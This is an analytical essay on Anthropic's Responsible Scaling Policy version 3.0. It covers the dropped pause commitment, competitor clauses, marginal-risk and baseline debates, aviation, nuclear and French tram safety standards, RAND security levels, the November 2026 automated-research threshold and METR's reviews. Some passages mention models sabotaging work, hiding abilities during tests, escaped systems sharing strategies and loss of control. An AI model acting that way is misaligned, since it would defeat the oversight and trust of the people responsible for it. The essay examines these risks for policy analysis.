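Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0, defended it at length in a personal capacity. He had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023, and wanted them to push companies into building safeguards, to test practices that governments could later require, and to build agreement about the risks. He says a voluntary pause by one company was never one of their main goals. He also says the old policy had begun to work against the goal of getting companies to build safeguards, because its later requirements were so far out of reach that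 they gave staff nothing practical to aim for.

Karnofsky's main example is information security. The old policy implied that Anthropic would have to protect its models from state-backed thieves once the models reached abilities that its leaders thought might well arrive within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to do this in time without pausing, perhaps for years, or restricting the business so severely that the effect would be similar. In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) cites the research organization RAND, which judged its own highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to need help from the national security community.

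A pause might still be worthwhile if it alarmed governments into acting. Karnofsky doubts that it would, because a company may become unable to show that its models are safe long before it can convince anyone that they are dangerous. Anthropic already has this problem with biology. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can't make a strong case that the risk is low. But the tests don't show that the risk is high either, and a large laboratory trial gave ambiguous results. By the time such studies are finished, more powerful models are available.

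Karnofsky argues that a company that paused at that stage would look alarmist, and that its rivals would find it easier to recruit staff and raise money. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would treat a leader's pause as an opportunity, and that a company proposing a general slowdown is more credible when it is winning. He accepts that pausing alone could be right in some future circumstances, but doesn't think anyone can specify them well enough in advance to make a binding promise.

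He also argues that automatic penalties discourage honesty. If declaring a threshold crossed means a pause or ruinously expensive safeguards, a company has a strong incentive to conclude that its model falls just short. Risk assessments then become less trustworthy as the danger grows. A Risk Report with no automatic penalty should be easier to write candidly.

Anthropic's own record gives this argument some support but also suggests a limit to it. In May 2025, the company could not establish whether a model had crossed the threshold for help with biological weapons, but it activated the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. The rule worked despite uncertain evidence, in a case where Anthropic later judged the safeguards' cost to the business reasonable. Anthropic removed the threshold for automating entry-level research, which was harder to judge by 2026, before it had to declare that threshold crossed.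 The removal fits Karnofsky's worry about bad incentives, but it also fits a critic's suspicion that the company dropped a rule shortly before it would have become inconvenient.

### The dispute over the broken promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) credits Anthropic with admitting in advance that it would not keep its earlier promises. But he argues that it still broke them, and that this makes later trust and coordination harder, both with Anthropic and between AI companies and governments. In a second post, he adds that many people had relied on the promises when making important decisions.

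Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, which had long warned that commitments might change if competitors didn't adopt similar ones. He concedes that the company is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. The 2024 footnote supports his account of the policy's wording, but Anthropic didn't invoke it. Instead, the company removed the commitment in all cases, while stating in the new policy that the situation it feared, in which one developer pauses while others continue without strong safeguards, "has not yet arisen".

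The loss of trust may matter beyond Anthropic's reputation. Each side's restraint can depend on how much restraint it expects from the other, as in the models of two racing states. A public pledge to pause can create that expectation even if the pledge is not entirely firm, and withdrawing it gives rivals reason to expect less restraint than before. Karnofsky considers this a small loss because he didn't expect any frontier developer to pause for long by itself under such a policy.

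The change may also give other companies an excuse to drop their own pledges, since they can now point out that the developer best known for caution dropped one. Williams and Freund note that many companies modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and fear that these companies will weaken their commitments without copying the Risk Reports and the Roadmap. The Future of Life Institute found retreats among Anthropic's rivals, but Anthropic can't have caused all of them, because the competitor clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind are a year older than version 3.0.

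Anthropic's reasoning also depends on the company staying more careful than its rivals while keeping up with them. If it has to give up the precautions that set it apart in order to keep up, the world gains less from having it at the frontier. The company responds that its unconditional commitments set a minimum. It is hard to judge how much that minimum protects against more capable models, because Anthropic writes that it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees" about the safety of AI that can automate research.

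Another objection starts from Anthropic's own diagnosis. If no company can act alone without falling behind, the remedy is a rule that binds them all, and Anthropic should be campaigning for one harder than anyone. Williams and Freund judged in early 2026 that Anthropic was doing less than its own logic suggested, though they acknowledged a difficult political climate. Karnofsky's view that sufficient regulation was unlikely doesn't fully answer them, because a leading developer's lobbying affects how likely it is. Nine months after the rewrite, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved closer to what these critics wanted. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he proposed legislation with compulsory risk assessments, outside testing and limits on how fast AI may be used to improve AI. He still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian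 states must not build powerful AI first.

Williams and Freund began with a negative view of version 3.0 and became more positive as they studied it. They saw three options for a company that couldn't meet its own future requirements:

- Anthropic could pause and fall behind.
- It could keep the pledge and use the exception when the time came, which would tempt it to argue that the added risk was small even when it wasn't.
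- It could drop the pledge openly and offer more transparency in return, which Williams and Freund prefer.

They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they saw the change as a smaller loss than many other critics did. They still expect it to make the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks, because a report admitting to such risks would cause less alarm than a halt. They also think Anthropic could have promised more without waiting for anyone else, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before it deploys models above a certain level of capability.

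They stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place, though news reports that it had eased its safety restrictions could easily suggest otherwise. The company weakened its commitment to stronger safeguards for later, more capable models. Those safeguards would have mattered more if danger grows with capability, but the old policy never clearly defined them, so nobody can say exactly how much protection Anthropic gave up.

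### The policy under pressure

The new rules soon applied to a real case when Anthropic disclosed on November 10, 2026, in a filing for its stock market launch, that it had met its threshold for automated AI research. One way to meet the threshold is for AI to replace the company's entire research staff at a competitive cost, and the other is for AI progress to run at twice its earlier pace for reasons that probably include automation. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based its decision on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

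The announcement is weak evidence that a company declares a threshold crossed more readily when the consequences are mild, because it came in a document for investors, and a company that leaves important facts out of such a document risks being sued. In August, Anthropic had reported that AI progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, saw the unredacted report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from its figures. METR thought the public version understated the acceleration and considered it plausible that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold by mid-July. Most of the researchers involved at both organizations, however, leaned towards thinking it had not.

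It is unclear whether the decision brings the competitor commitments into force. They apply to a highly capable model that exists or will exist soon, but the part of the threshold about faster progress describes a trend across many models. Anthropic does not consider its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold, and the filing refers to future models without naming them or giving dates. Even if one is imminent, Anthropic would have to delay it only if the company clearly led its competitors or they all had strong safeguards. In November, Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications".

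Anthropic still postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Amodei described this as a voluntary step to improve safeguards, not a response to an incident, and said that the company had used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. A frontier developer was therefore able to delay training by some weeks without a promise from its rivals, but this doesn't show whether it could accept the pause of months or years that Karnofsky feared.

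Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days in the rules proposed for the industry.

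## If a rival has already dropped its safeguards, does dropping yours add risk?

If a rival's model can help someone make a biological weapon and has almost no safeguards, a terrorist whom your model refuses can get the same help from the rival's. Your filters still take money and time and turn away some honest biologists, but they stop few attacks. Anthropic made this argument in its May 2025 policy, as quoted by Williams and colleagues, saying that the extra risk from lowering its own safeguards in such a case "would be small".

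Biosecurity researchers sometimes reason the same way. If several laboratories already work with a virus, one more laboratory adds fairly little risk, whereas work on a new pathogen creates a new danger. But Williams and colleagues point out that those laboratories work under strict regulatory oversight, unlike frontier AI developers.

### What the company would need to know

Williams and colleagues break the argument into three things that a company has to establish before it lowers its safeguards:

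1. The rival's model has crossed the capability threshold.
2. The rival's safeguards really are weaker.
3. Lowering the company's own safeguards would not meaningfully increase total risk.

The companies' frameworks don't explain how they would establish any of these.

Judging a rival's model is harder than judging your own, and even that is difficult. In May 2025, for example, Anthropic was uncertain about its own model's capabilities relating to biological weapons. For a rival's model, a company may have to rely on published test results and press releases, which can be incomplete, use different tests or exaggerate performance. It can test the model itself once it is released, and OpenAI and Anthropic have evaluated each other's models. But Anthropic's old clause also covered rivals that were about to cross a threshold, and outsiders usually can't test an unreleased model.

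Safeguards are even harder to compare. Companies keep some of them secret for commercial or security reasons, and a model's answers don't reveal everything its developer did before release. Two developers can also achieve similar protection with different techniques. Williams and colleagues add that companies seem to lack rigorous ways to measure how well even their own safeguards work.

A company that overestimates a rival's model, or underestimates the rival's safeguards, will drop protections that were still reducing risk. This is much more dangerous than making the opposite mistakes, which only waste money and time. Competitive pressure makes the dangerous mistakes more likely because they let a company save money and move faster.

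Even if the company knew everything about its rival, it would have to decide how large an increase in total risk is "meaningful", and then which safeguards it could weaken, and by how much, without exceeding that limit. The answer depends on the kind of risk.

### Misuse: will wrongdoers switch?

The total risk of misuse stays the same only if wrongdoers know about the rival's model, can switch to it easily and gain nothing from using both models together. Williams and colleagues consider the first two conditions questionable and the last one unlikely to hold.

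An attacker may not know which model is most dangerous, especially if nobody has published what it can do, and may simply use the best-known one. Switching models is usually easy, but moving from an online chatbot to a downloadable model can require more computing power and technical skill. Models can also have complementary strengths, so an attacker might achieve more with two unguarded models than with either alone.

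The risk you add by dropping your safeguards depends on how many people would have used the rival's model anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people want help with a weapon, and 70 of them find the rival's unguarded model and manage to use it. The other 30 try yours, and your safeguards stop 27 of them, so 73 people get help. If you drop your safeguards, all 100 get help, an increase of 37%. If 99 of the 100 had used the rival's model, your safeguards would have stopped at most one person, and the futility argument would be nearly right.

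The argument is strongest when the rival has released its model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, for anyone to download. Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025), in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, point out that a developer can quickly withdraw a closed model, which people use through the developer's own service, but can't effectively withdraw open weights. A company that lowers its safeguards because of a rival's closed model may therefore lose that reason a week later, if the rival withdraws the model. If the company responded by releasing its own model's weights, it can't undo the release.

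The same distinction matters for theft, since a thief gains little by stealing a model when an equally capable one is free to download. The EU's code of practice seems to let companies compare their models with open ones when deciding how well to protect them from theft, but is less clear on whether they can do so for other safeguards.

### Accidents and loss of control

Accidents can happen with any weakly guarded model, whereas a wrongdoer can choose the most dangerous one. A chatbot might give its users bad medical advice or worsen their delusions. When a second company drops its safeguards, it exposes its own users to these dangers too, so the total harm grows with the number of people exposed. Most of these harms are far from catastrophic, but the risk of losing control of AI can also grow with the number of weakly guarded systems.

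Williams and colleagues give the example of a system with a 1% chance of causing a loss of control, and say that adding a second such system could double the risk. If the two chances are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a loss of control is 1 − 0.99 × 0.99, or 1.99%. With ten such systems, it is about 9.6%.

By the same arithmetic, your safeguards remove almost as much risk when the rival has none. Suppose they would reduce your system's risk from 1% to 0.1%. If the rival's system were perfectly safe, they would lower the total risk by 0.9 percentage points. If the rival's system carries a 1% risk, they lower the total from 1.99% to about 1.10%, a reduction of 0.89 points, which is only about a hundredth less.

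In general, an unsafe rival reduces the benefit of your safeguards in proportion to its chance of causing a disaster. If that chance is 50%, your safeguards keep half the value they would have if the rival were safe. For loss of control, the argument that your safeguards are futile therefore works only when a disaster is close to certain even if you don't cause one.

Real systems aren't fully independent, because developers use similar techniques. If two systems had the same hidden flaw, so that they would either both fail or both work, the second would add no risk. But two systems could also be more than twice as dangerous as one. Williams and colleagues suggest that several escaped systems might amplify each other's harmful behavior, or exchange code and strategies and become harder to control.

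### How small increases add up

A developer that measures only added risk needs a baseline. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) starts from a world without large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and estimates the risk there from historical frequencies, case studies and expert judgment. It then estimates how much the models add. Loss of control over AI has no such baseline, because it cannot happen in a world without AI. Compared with that world, all of the risk is added. The added risk can look small only if the baseline already includes other dangerous AI systems.

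Alaga and Chen call these two kinds of baseline "pre-AI" and "post-AI" in *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting*. A pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, stays fixed when a company releases a more dangerous model, but a post-AI baseline rises. Every new model can look safe compared with a rising baseline while the total risk becomes unacceptable.

Suppose the yearly chance of some catastrophe was 0.10% before AI, a rule lets each new model raise it slightly above the level set by the last one, and developers use the full allowance each time. The table uses invented numbers to compare a rule that allows an extra 0.01 percentage points per release with one that allows an extra 10% of the previous level.

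| Releases so far | Risk if each adds 0.01 points | Risk if each adds 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| 10 | 0.20% | 0.26% |
| 20 | 0.30% | 0.67% |
| 40 | 0.50% | 4.5% |

Suppose one rule lets each release add 10% of the original risk, while another lets each release raise the current risk by 10%. Both allow the same increase for the first release, but after 40 releases the risk is five times its original level under the first rule and 45 times under the second, even if every developer complies. If the original risk were 0.1% and society could tolerate 0.2%, the risk under the second rule would exceed that limit at the eighth release. Raman and colleagues warn of this kind of exponential growth when developers use existing models as the baseline. A developer that compared its model with the pre-AI level would see the whole increase.

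A limit on each release also doesn't restrict how often developers may release models. The AI researcher David Scott Krueger argues in a forum post, *marginal risk is bs*, that a developer can stay within such a limit by making the same progress in smaller steps. A limit per month or year would close that loophole, but only if it covered all developers together. If ten companies each add 1% in a month, the total risk rises by about 10%.

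Risk can accumulate in this way even without rivals, if a company uses its own previous model as the baseline. With rivals, risk can also rise abruptly, and Williams and colleagues warn that a single company could set off a sudden race to the bottom. They contrast this with a "boiling frog" effect, in which each small increase seems justified and nobody notices the total. Microsoft's risk assessment considers how much a model adds to tools that are already available. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticizes this approach because it makes the assessment depend on other companies' tolerance for risk.

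The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, calls this problem "risk creep" in its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025). But the Forum also objects to a fixed baseline, because it could handicap a developer whose rivals use weaker safeguards and would ignore changes in the threat that are unrelated to AI.

The worry about handicapping a developer repeats the competitive threat argument, which is irrelevant to how dangerous a model is. The point about other changes is a fair technical objection, because a 2023 baseline will be out of date if, for example, laboratory equipment becomes cheaper. That is a reason to update the baseline for cheaper equipment, but not to include a rival's unguarded model in it.

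A company can also use different baselines for different decisions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, in 2025 Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline when it first assessed how dangerous a model was, and considered rivals only when deciding which safeguards to require. Under that approach, a rival's release can still lead to weaker safeguards, but it doesn't make the company's own model look less dangerous. Alaga and Chen recommend that developers state which baseline they use, disclose more about what drives the risk, and prepare to reduce the total risk before it becomes unacceptable. Someone would have to track that total, and Ziosi and colleagues list measuring the accumulation of risk across the industry as an open problem.

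### How French trams avoid a falling standard

Comparing a new system with existing ones doesn't have to lower standards. European transport regulation has a principle called GAMAB, from the French for "globally at least as good". The version in French law, GAME, replaces "as good" with "equivalent". *Principe GAME (Globalement au moins équivalent)* (2022), a guide from STRMTG, the French state's technical service for ski lifts and guided transport, explains how it applies to trams and metros. A new system must be at least as safe overall as existing or comparable ones, taking into account advances in engineering practice and lessons from operation, so the standard tends to rise over time.

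An applicant that wants to compare its system with an existing one must choose a reference system that has a good safety record and that state inspectors accept. The applicant must also understand the reference system thoroughly and identify every difference from the new one. Competitor clauses work almost the opposite way, because a rival's model becomes relevant precisely when its safeguards are weak. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had killed more people.

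In its guide, STRMTG also bars tram operators from claiming credit for passengers who would otherwise have traveled by road, even if the tram is safer than a car. It warns that allowing this would inevitably lower the safety of future systems. An AI company would be making a similar claim if it defended weaker safeguards by saying that its customers would otherwise use something worse.

If no comparable system or relevant engineering standard exists, the applicant must analyze the risks directly and show that the system meets a safety target set in advance. STRMTG's *Principe « GAME » Globalement Au Moins Équivalent* (2025) explains that French rules for automated road vehicles provide for a specific safety study in such cases. Global Railway Review describes a similar fallback in European rail. Frontier AI would probably need this kind of study too, because its models have no long safety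 record and a few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the chance of a rare one. A developer that followed the French approach would therefore have to estimate absolute risk after all.

Brakes on one city's trams still protect passengers even if another city's trams are dangerous. With AI, however, a terrorist can switch from a safe model to a dangerous one, so GAMAB is a better guide for accidents than for misuse.

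### Is marginal risk a sound concept?

Krueger objects to the whole approach. He imagines a laboratory with such poor security that it has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic. If a second laboratory turned out to be just as careless, the first one's conduct would still be unacceptable, and there would still be good reason to fix its security. Over a year, the risk of a pandemic is 11% with one such laboratory and 21% with two independent ones.

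He also argues that a developer's marginal risk can't be very small compared with the total, because there are only three to ten frontier developers. As a rough estimate, each would account for between a third and a tenth of the risk, and a tenth of an unacceptable risk of human extinction is probably still unacceptable.

A commenter on *marginal risk is bs* replied with a counterexample. In it, three developers each have an independent 80% chance of building AI that could kill everyone, and each has only a 10% chance of aligning it well enough to prevent that. The first such AI decides the outcome, because a well-aligned one would stop more dangerous ones from emerging. The chance that at least one developer builds such an AI is 99.2%, and 90% of those cases end in catastrophe, so the total risk is 89.28%. With two developers, it is 86.4%. Removing one developer therefore lowers the risk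 by only 2.88 percentage points, far less than a third of the total. Most of the risk exists even with a single developer, who would create a 72% risk alone.

Krueger accepted that his estimate was too simple and said he would correct the post. He noted that the estimate works better when the risks are small, as in the example of two systems with a 1% risk each. The commenter agreed that calculating marginal risk this way ignores the possibility of coordination. If all three developers stopped, the risk would fall from 89% to zero.

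But the counterexample is about a developer that leaves the race, and a developer that keeps its safeguards may stay in it. If one of the three has a 50% chance of aligning its AI and is still as likely as the others to finish first, the risk of catastrophe falls from 89% to 76%. If the extra care makes it always finish behind any other developer that succeeds, the risk falls only to 88%. So a developer's safeguards can reduce the risk substantially even when its departure would barely change it, provided that the safeguards don't make the developer fall behind.

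Another objection on the forum was that nobody justifies building advanced AI by saying their own marginal risk is small, and that developers build it because they think they improve the odds of a good outcome. Krueger replied that he was criticizing the use of marginal risk as an established concept, not any particular person's reasons. Anthropic's case for its 2026 rewrite relies mainly on improving the odds, but its earlier clause and OpenAI's current one rely on the added risk being small.

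Marginal risk is still useful for finding out what a particular safeguard achieves, and all the calculations above use it. But it is a poor test of whether the remaining danger is acceptable, because every developer can pass while the total risk keeps rising.

### Who is liable when everyone is careless?

The law has dealt with a similar problem. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who develops mesothelioma, a form of cancer, after working at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each mining company could correctly say that the worker would have become ill without its contribution, but if courts accepted this from all five, nobody would be liable. Courts in some jurisdictions would instead hold every company liable for failing to protect the worker, setting aside the usual "but-for" test, which asks whether the harm would have happened without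 the defendant's conduct.

Under Meta's February 2025 framework, a model reached the "critical" threshold only if a catastrophic scenario would not occur without "this particular model", which is close to a but-for test. Read literally, this means two equally dangerous models could both stay below the threshold, because the scenario could occur with either one.

A company may be especially exposed to liability if it recognizes a risk, adopts safeguards and later weakens them because of a competitor. Williams and colleagues, who don't attempt a full legal analysis, argue that such a company would struggle to claim that any resulting harm was unforeseeable. OpenAI's clause requires a public acknowledgement, which a claimant could also use as evidence.

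## How much safety would be enough, and who decides inside a company?

Courts assign blame after harm occurs, while aviation and nuclear regulators try to settle beforehand how much risk is tolerable. They state this limit as a number, and the manufacturer or operator has to show that the risk stays below it.

### Where the numbers come from

The aviation limit of one in a billion per flight-hour came from accident records. Regulators counted about one serious accident per million flight-hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to failures of the aircraft's own systems. They wanted new designs to do no worse, so all system failures together could cause at most one serious accident per ten million hours. They then assumed, with little evidence, that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures, and allotted each an equal share. An engineer can therefore check one control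 system against that limit without analyzing the whole aircraft.

Even when British nuclear regulators consider a risk tolerable, with a yearly chance of death between one in a million and one in 10,000, they require the operator to keep adding protection until the cost of the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission set a relative limit in its 1986 safety goals, under which reactor accidents should add no more than 0.1% to a nearby resident's risk of sudden death from all other accidents. A careless competitor can't raise that baseline much, because it reflects the dangers of ordinary life.

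Officials chose all these figures, partly for convenience. But the figures are public, so nobody can relax them without others noticing.

A limit on AI risk would need to be divided in the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a society accepts a one in 10,000 yearly chance of catastrophe from all frontier AI, and divides it equally among five developers and four types of danger. Each developer could then create a yearly risk of at most one in 200,000 from each type. A developer that wanted a larger share would have to negotiate for it with another developer. Developers avoid that negotiation when they compare their models with a rival's latest one instead.

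AI developers can't yet show that they meet a limit like this. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, point out that older industries learned from their accidents, but some AI disasters could be irreversible. Dangerous abilities may also appear suddenly, and a capable model, unlike an aircraft part, might behave differently during tests to hide them.

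Companies rely on capability thresholds and expert judgement. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes its case on misalignment through eight claims, with headings such as "Expected harm from known misalignment is low". Another heading describes a severe hidden form of misalignment as "very unlikely". Unless someone assigns numbers to words like "low" and "very unlikely", two readers can agree with the same claim even though their estimates of the risk differ tenfold.

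A company that chooses its safeguards also chooses a level of risk, even if it never writes that level down. There is a reasonable argument for leaving the number out, since a made-up probability can create false confidence, but Stelling and colleagues argue that without it, outsiders can't examine the company's choice and have trouble noticing when it changes.

### What twelve companies had put in writing

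Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%. The median was 18%. A company that matched the highest score on each criterion would have scored 51% overall.

| Part of the framework | Median score | Score for copying the best practice on every criterion |
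|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards and monitoring | 21% | 54% |
| Finding risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analyzing risks and setting limits | 17% | 28% |

The last row is the worrying one because all twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a tolerable risk. They could improve their governance a great deal overall by adopting each other's practices, but they would gain little there. Many thresholds depend on words such as "severe" or "acceptable", without a measurable condition. Even Google DeepMind, which did best at linking its thresholds and safeguards to the remaining risk, had not properly stated what risk it would tolerate.

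Independent oversight was also weak. The median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a similar position. Seven companies scored 0% on involving internal auditors. Most frameworks used phrases like "may consider" for major steps such as pausing development, and did not make clear who could veto a decision.

These scores measure written commitments, so a company with careful staff and a vague document would score badly. The scoring also involves judgement, and the benchmark comes from SaferAI's own earlier work. Still, a vague document gives a regulator little to enforce, and California's SB 53 requires a company to comply with its own framework. The scores also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy, so the highest score is for a version that no longer applies.

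### The gap in Anthropic's own table

Anthropic's current policy sets out four levels of dangerous ability. For each, it describes both what Anthropic plans to do and what Anthropic thinks the whole industry would need to do to keep catastrophic risk reliably low, so readers can compare the two.

| Ability of the AI | Anthropic's own plan | What the industry would need | Does Anthropic expect to meet the industry standard? |
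|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep its existing ASL-3 protections or better ones | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more dangerous | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Replaces the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind | Extend protections of ASL-3 strength to more uses, and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-funded teams, with security around RAND Security Level 4 | It doesn't say |
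| Has enough access and cunning to sabotage important work | Report on the AI's abilities, its tendencies and the monitoring | A strong argument that the AI won't commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much likelier | Yes, without a guarantee |
| Automates or dramatically speeds up research | Do security research, log all critical AI development, test alignment and safeguards, publish reviewed reports | A strong argument covering major states, malicious insiders and the AI itself, with security around Level 4 | It expects to lead the industry, without a guarantee |

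The two columns are similar for the dangers Anthropic already faces and differ more for those it expects later. In the last row, the industry would have to demonstrate a result, while Anthropic plans a set of activities. Anthropic could complete them all and still be unable to argue that the risk is contained.

Mowshowitz concludes that if the industry column describes what would keep everyone safe, anything less from Anthropic is by definition not enough. At a minimum, he expects the company to match that column while it is ahead. Anthropic has promised something close to this, but only if it has clear evidence of a significant lead. It defends doing less by arguing that one developer can't make the whole industry safe. That is true of the total risk, but it doesn't explain why the company's own models would need less protection from theft.

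### Security against a state

It is easiest to say how much protection is enough in the case of theft, because security experts can specify which attackers each level should stop. RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights* describes five levels. Level 1 should stop amateurs, Level 2 a professional hacker who spends a few weeks on the attack, and Level 3 a criminal syndicate or an insider. Level 4 should stop routine operations by the leading state hacking agencies. RAND assumes that about 100 specialists spend a year and up to $10 million on one such target, using a state's infrastructure. Level 5 should stop the same agencies when the theft is a top priority and they commit about 1,000 people, several years and up to $1 billion.

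RAND considered Level 5 impossible for now. The standard in Anthropic's table is lower, though its wording makes it sound higher. In the last row, the industry has to show that even teams backed by "top-tier states" won't become much more dangerous by stealing a model, which Anthropic thinks would likely mean security around Level 4. By RAND's definitions, a leading state might still succeed at the theft if it put its full effort into it, so the recommended industry standard could also fall short of the sufficient level.

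Anthropic's guaranteed protections fall even further short. In May 2025, the month it activated them, the company narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders or insiders working for a state. It reasoned that the relevant danger came from large numbers of people getting weapons advice from an unguarded model, and that a jailbreak (a trick that gets a model past its safeguards) was more likely to cause this than a theft. That argument was sensible for the models of the time. For AI that automates research, however, the industry column requires protection against malicious employees with the highest level of access, including the chief executive.

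At this point, Anthropic plans to complete "moonshot" research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers. Research may be the right first step when nobody knows how to build the protection, but a thief can steal the model during the research.

The level of security required also depends on international rules. Under Anthropic's recommendations, developers in a credible safety regime don't have to treat each other as potential thieves, so the standard depends on the strongest attacker outside the regime. A deal between rivals would therefore make sufficient security cheaper than it is in a race. A company that races ahead of a hostile state without sufficient security may be building a model that the state steals and uses.

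### The threshold of November 2026

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic declared that the threshold in the last row of its table, for automated research, had been met because of the pace of progress.

Anthropic defines a doubled pace as two years of progress in one. This is a demanding test because progress compounds. If computing power and algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a doubled pace means an 81-fold gain in a year. The baseline is the fastest sustained progress the company has seen without much help from AI, or the rate it would expect without such help, whichever is higher. It must also be plausible that automation caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further.

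Anthropic narrowed this definition on July 8, 2026. The July version excludes cases where AI tools only make up for a slowdown in progress from other sources. Research would be far slower without AI in such cases, but the overall pace stays steady, which is no reason to expect an acceleration. The company explained the change publicly and admitted that the threshold had "proven difficult to operationalize". In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz expects a developer to change a threshold or find a way around it if crossing it seems harmless. The July edit fits that suspicion, but the declaration four months later doesn't, since Anthropic could have kept calling the evidence unclear.

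The 2025 policy would have required much more. NBC DFW's *Anthropic announces updates on security safeguards for its AI models* described the rule at the time as calling for new security before the rollout of any model that could speed up AI development too much. At a minimum, Anthropic needed protection against theft by states, and without it the company would have had to pause. Anthropic also expected to need an affirmative case that the risks were acceptable. Stelling and colleagues recommend this kind of rule, in which a measured danger requires a specified protection and the company stops if it can't provide it.

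However, Anthropic might not have crossed the older threshold. It used the average pace from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline and required effective computing power, a measure that counts better algorithms as extra hardware, to grow about 1,000-fold in a year. The current rule uses a different baseline and a broader measure of progress, so a company could meet one without meeting the other.

Under the current policy, Anthropic must carry out the activities listed in its own column, and must delay only in the situations involving competitors that the policy's appendix describes. It had finished one of the activities before the announcement. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed an automated system for finding jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters on October 6, almost three months early. The system was meant to match or beat the hundreds of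 outsiders in the company's reward program. Anthropic also postponed its next training run, though it described this as voluntary.

The announcement was easy to miss. Zinner compared three versions of Anthropic's stock market filing. In the first, from October 26, the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later, it added that this had already happened. In the November 10 version, it included the decision and removed the statement that none of its current models exceeded the threshold. Two days later, Zinner could find no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page.

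Basing the decision on expected progress helps a company act in time. Test scores are available only after the research that produced them, so a company that waits for proof will decide too late. But outsiders can check a test score more easily than a forecast, and Anthropic did not publish the forecasts behind its decision.

### What METR could and couldn't confirm

Much of the public evidence on Anthropic's risk assessments comes from METR, which reviewed them several times in 2026. In May, METR (2026) judged that the company's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research. The report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and METR had found in earlier research that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

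The October review covered the risk that misaligned models might commit sabotage. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk from the models of July 2026 was low. They gave the models' limited capabilities as the main reason, ahead of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. If they are right, the low estimate is unlikely to hold for long, because Anthropic is working to make its models more capable.

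The nonprofit METR published two more reports on November 5. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, though it thought the models might already have crossed the threshold. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on 11 weeks of access to internal data and staff.

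METR's best estimate was that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before October 2025. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports a factor of 1.9 for the company's index of test scores, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR put the overall speed-up between 1.3 and 3 and attributed about 80% of it to AI. Both ranges include the threshold of 2, so the data can't show whether Anthropic had crossed it. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* recounts that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but wrote in her own name, read her colleagues' findings as showing that it had.

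Employees who used the strongest internal model estimated that AI made them 12 times as productive on average, far more than the measured doubling. The estimates come from informal polls and interviews, the type of evidence METR had criticized in May. Faster staff also don't speed up progress proportionally if experiments still take time and computing power.

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder who leads much of the company's safety work, defended this in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster. He also promised a report with the company's own analysis.

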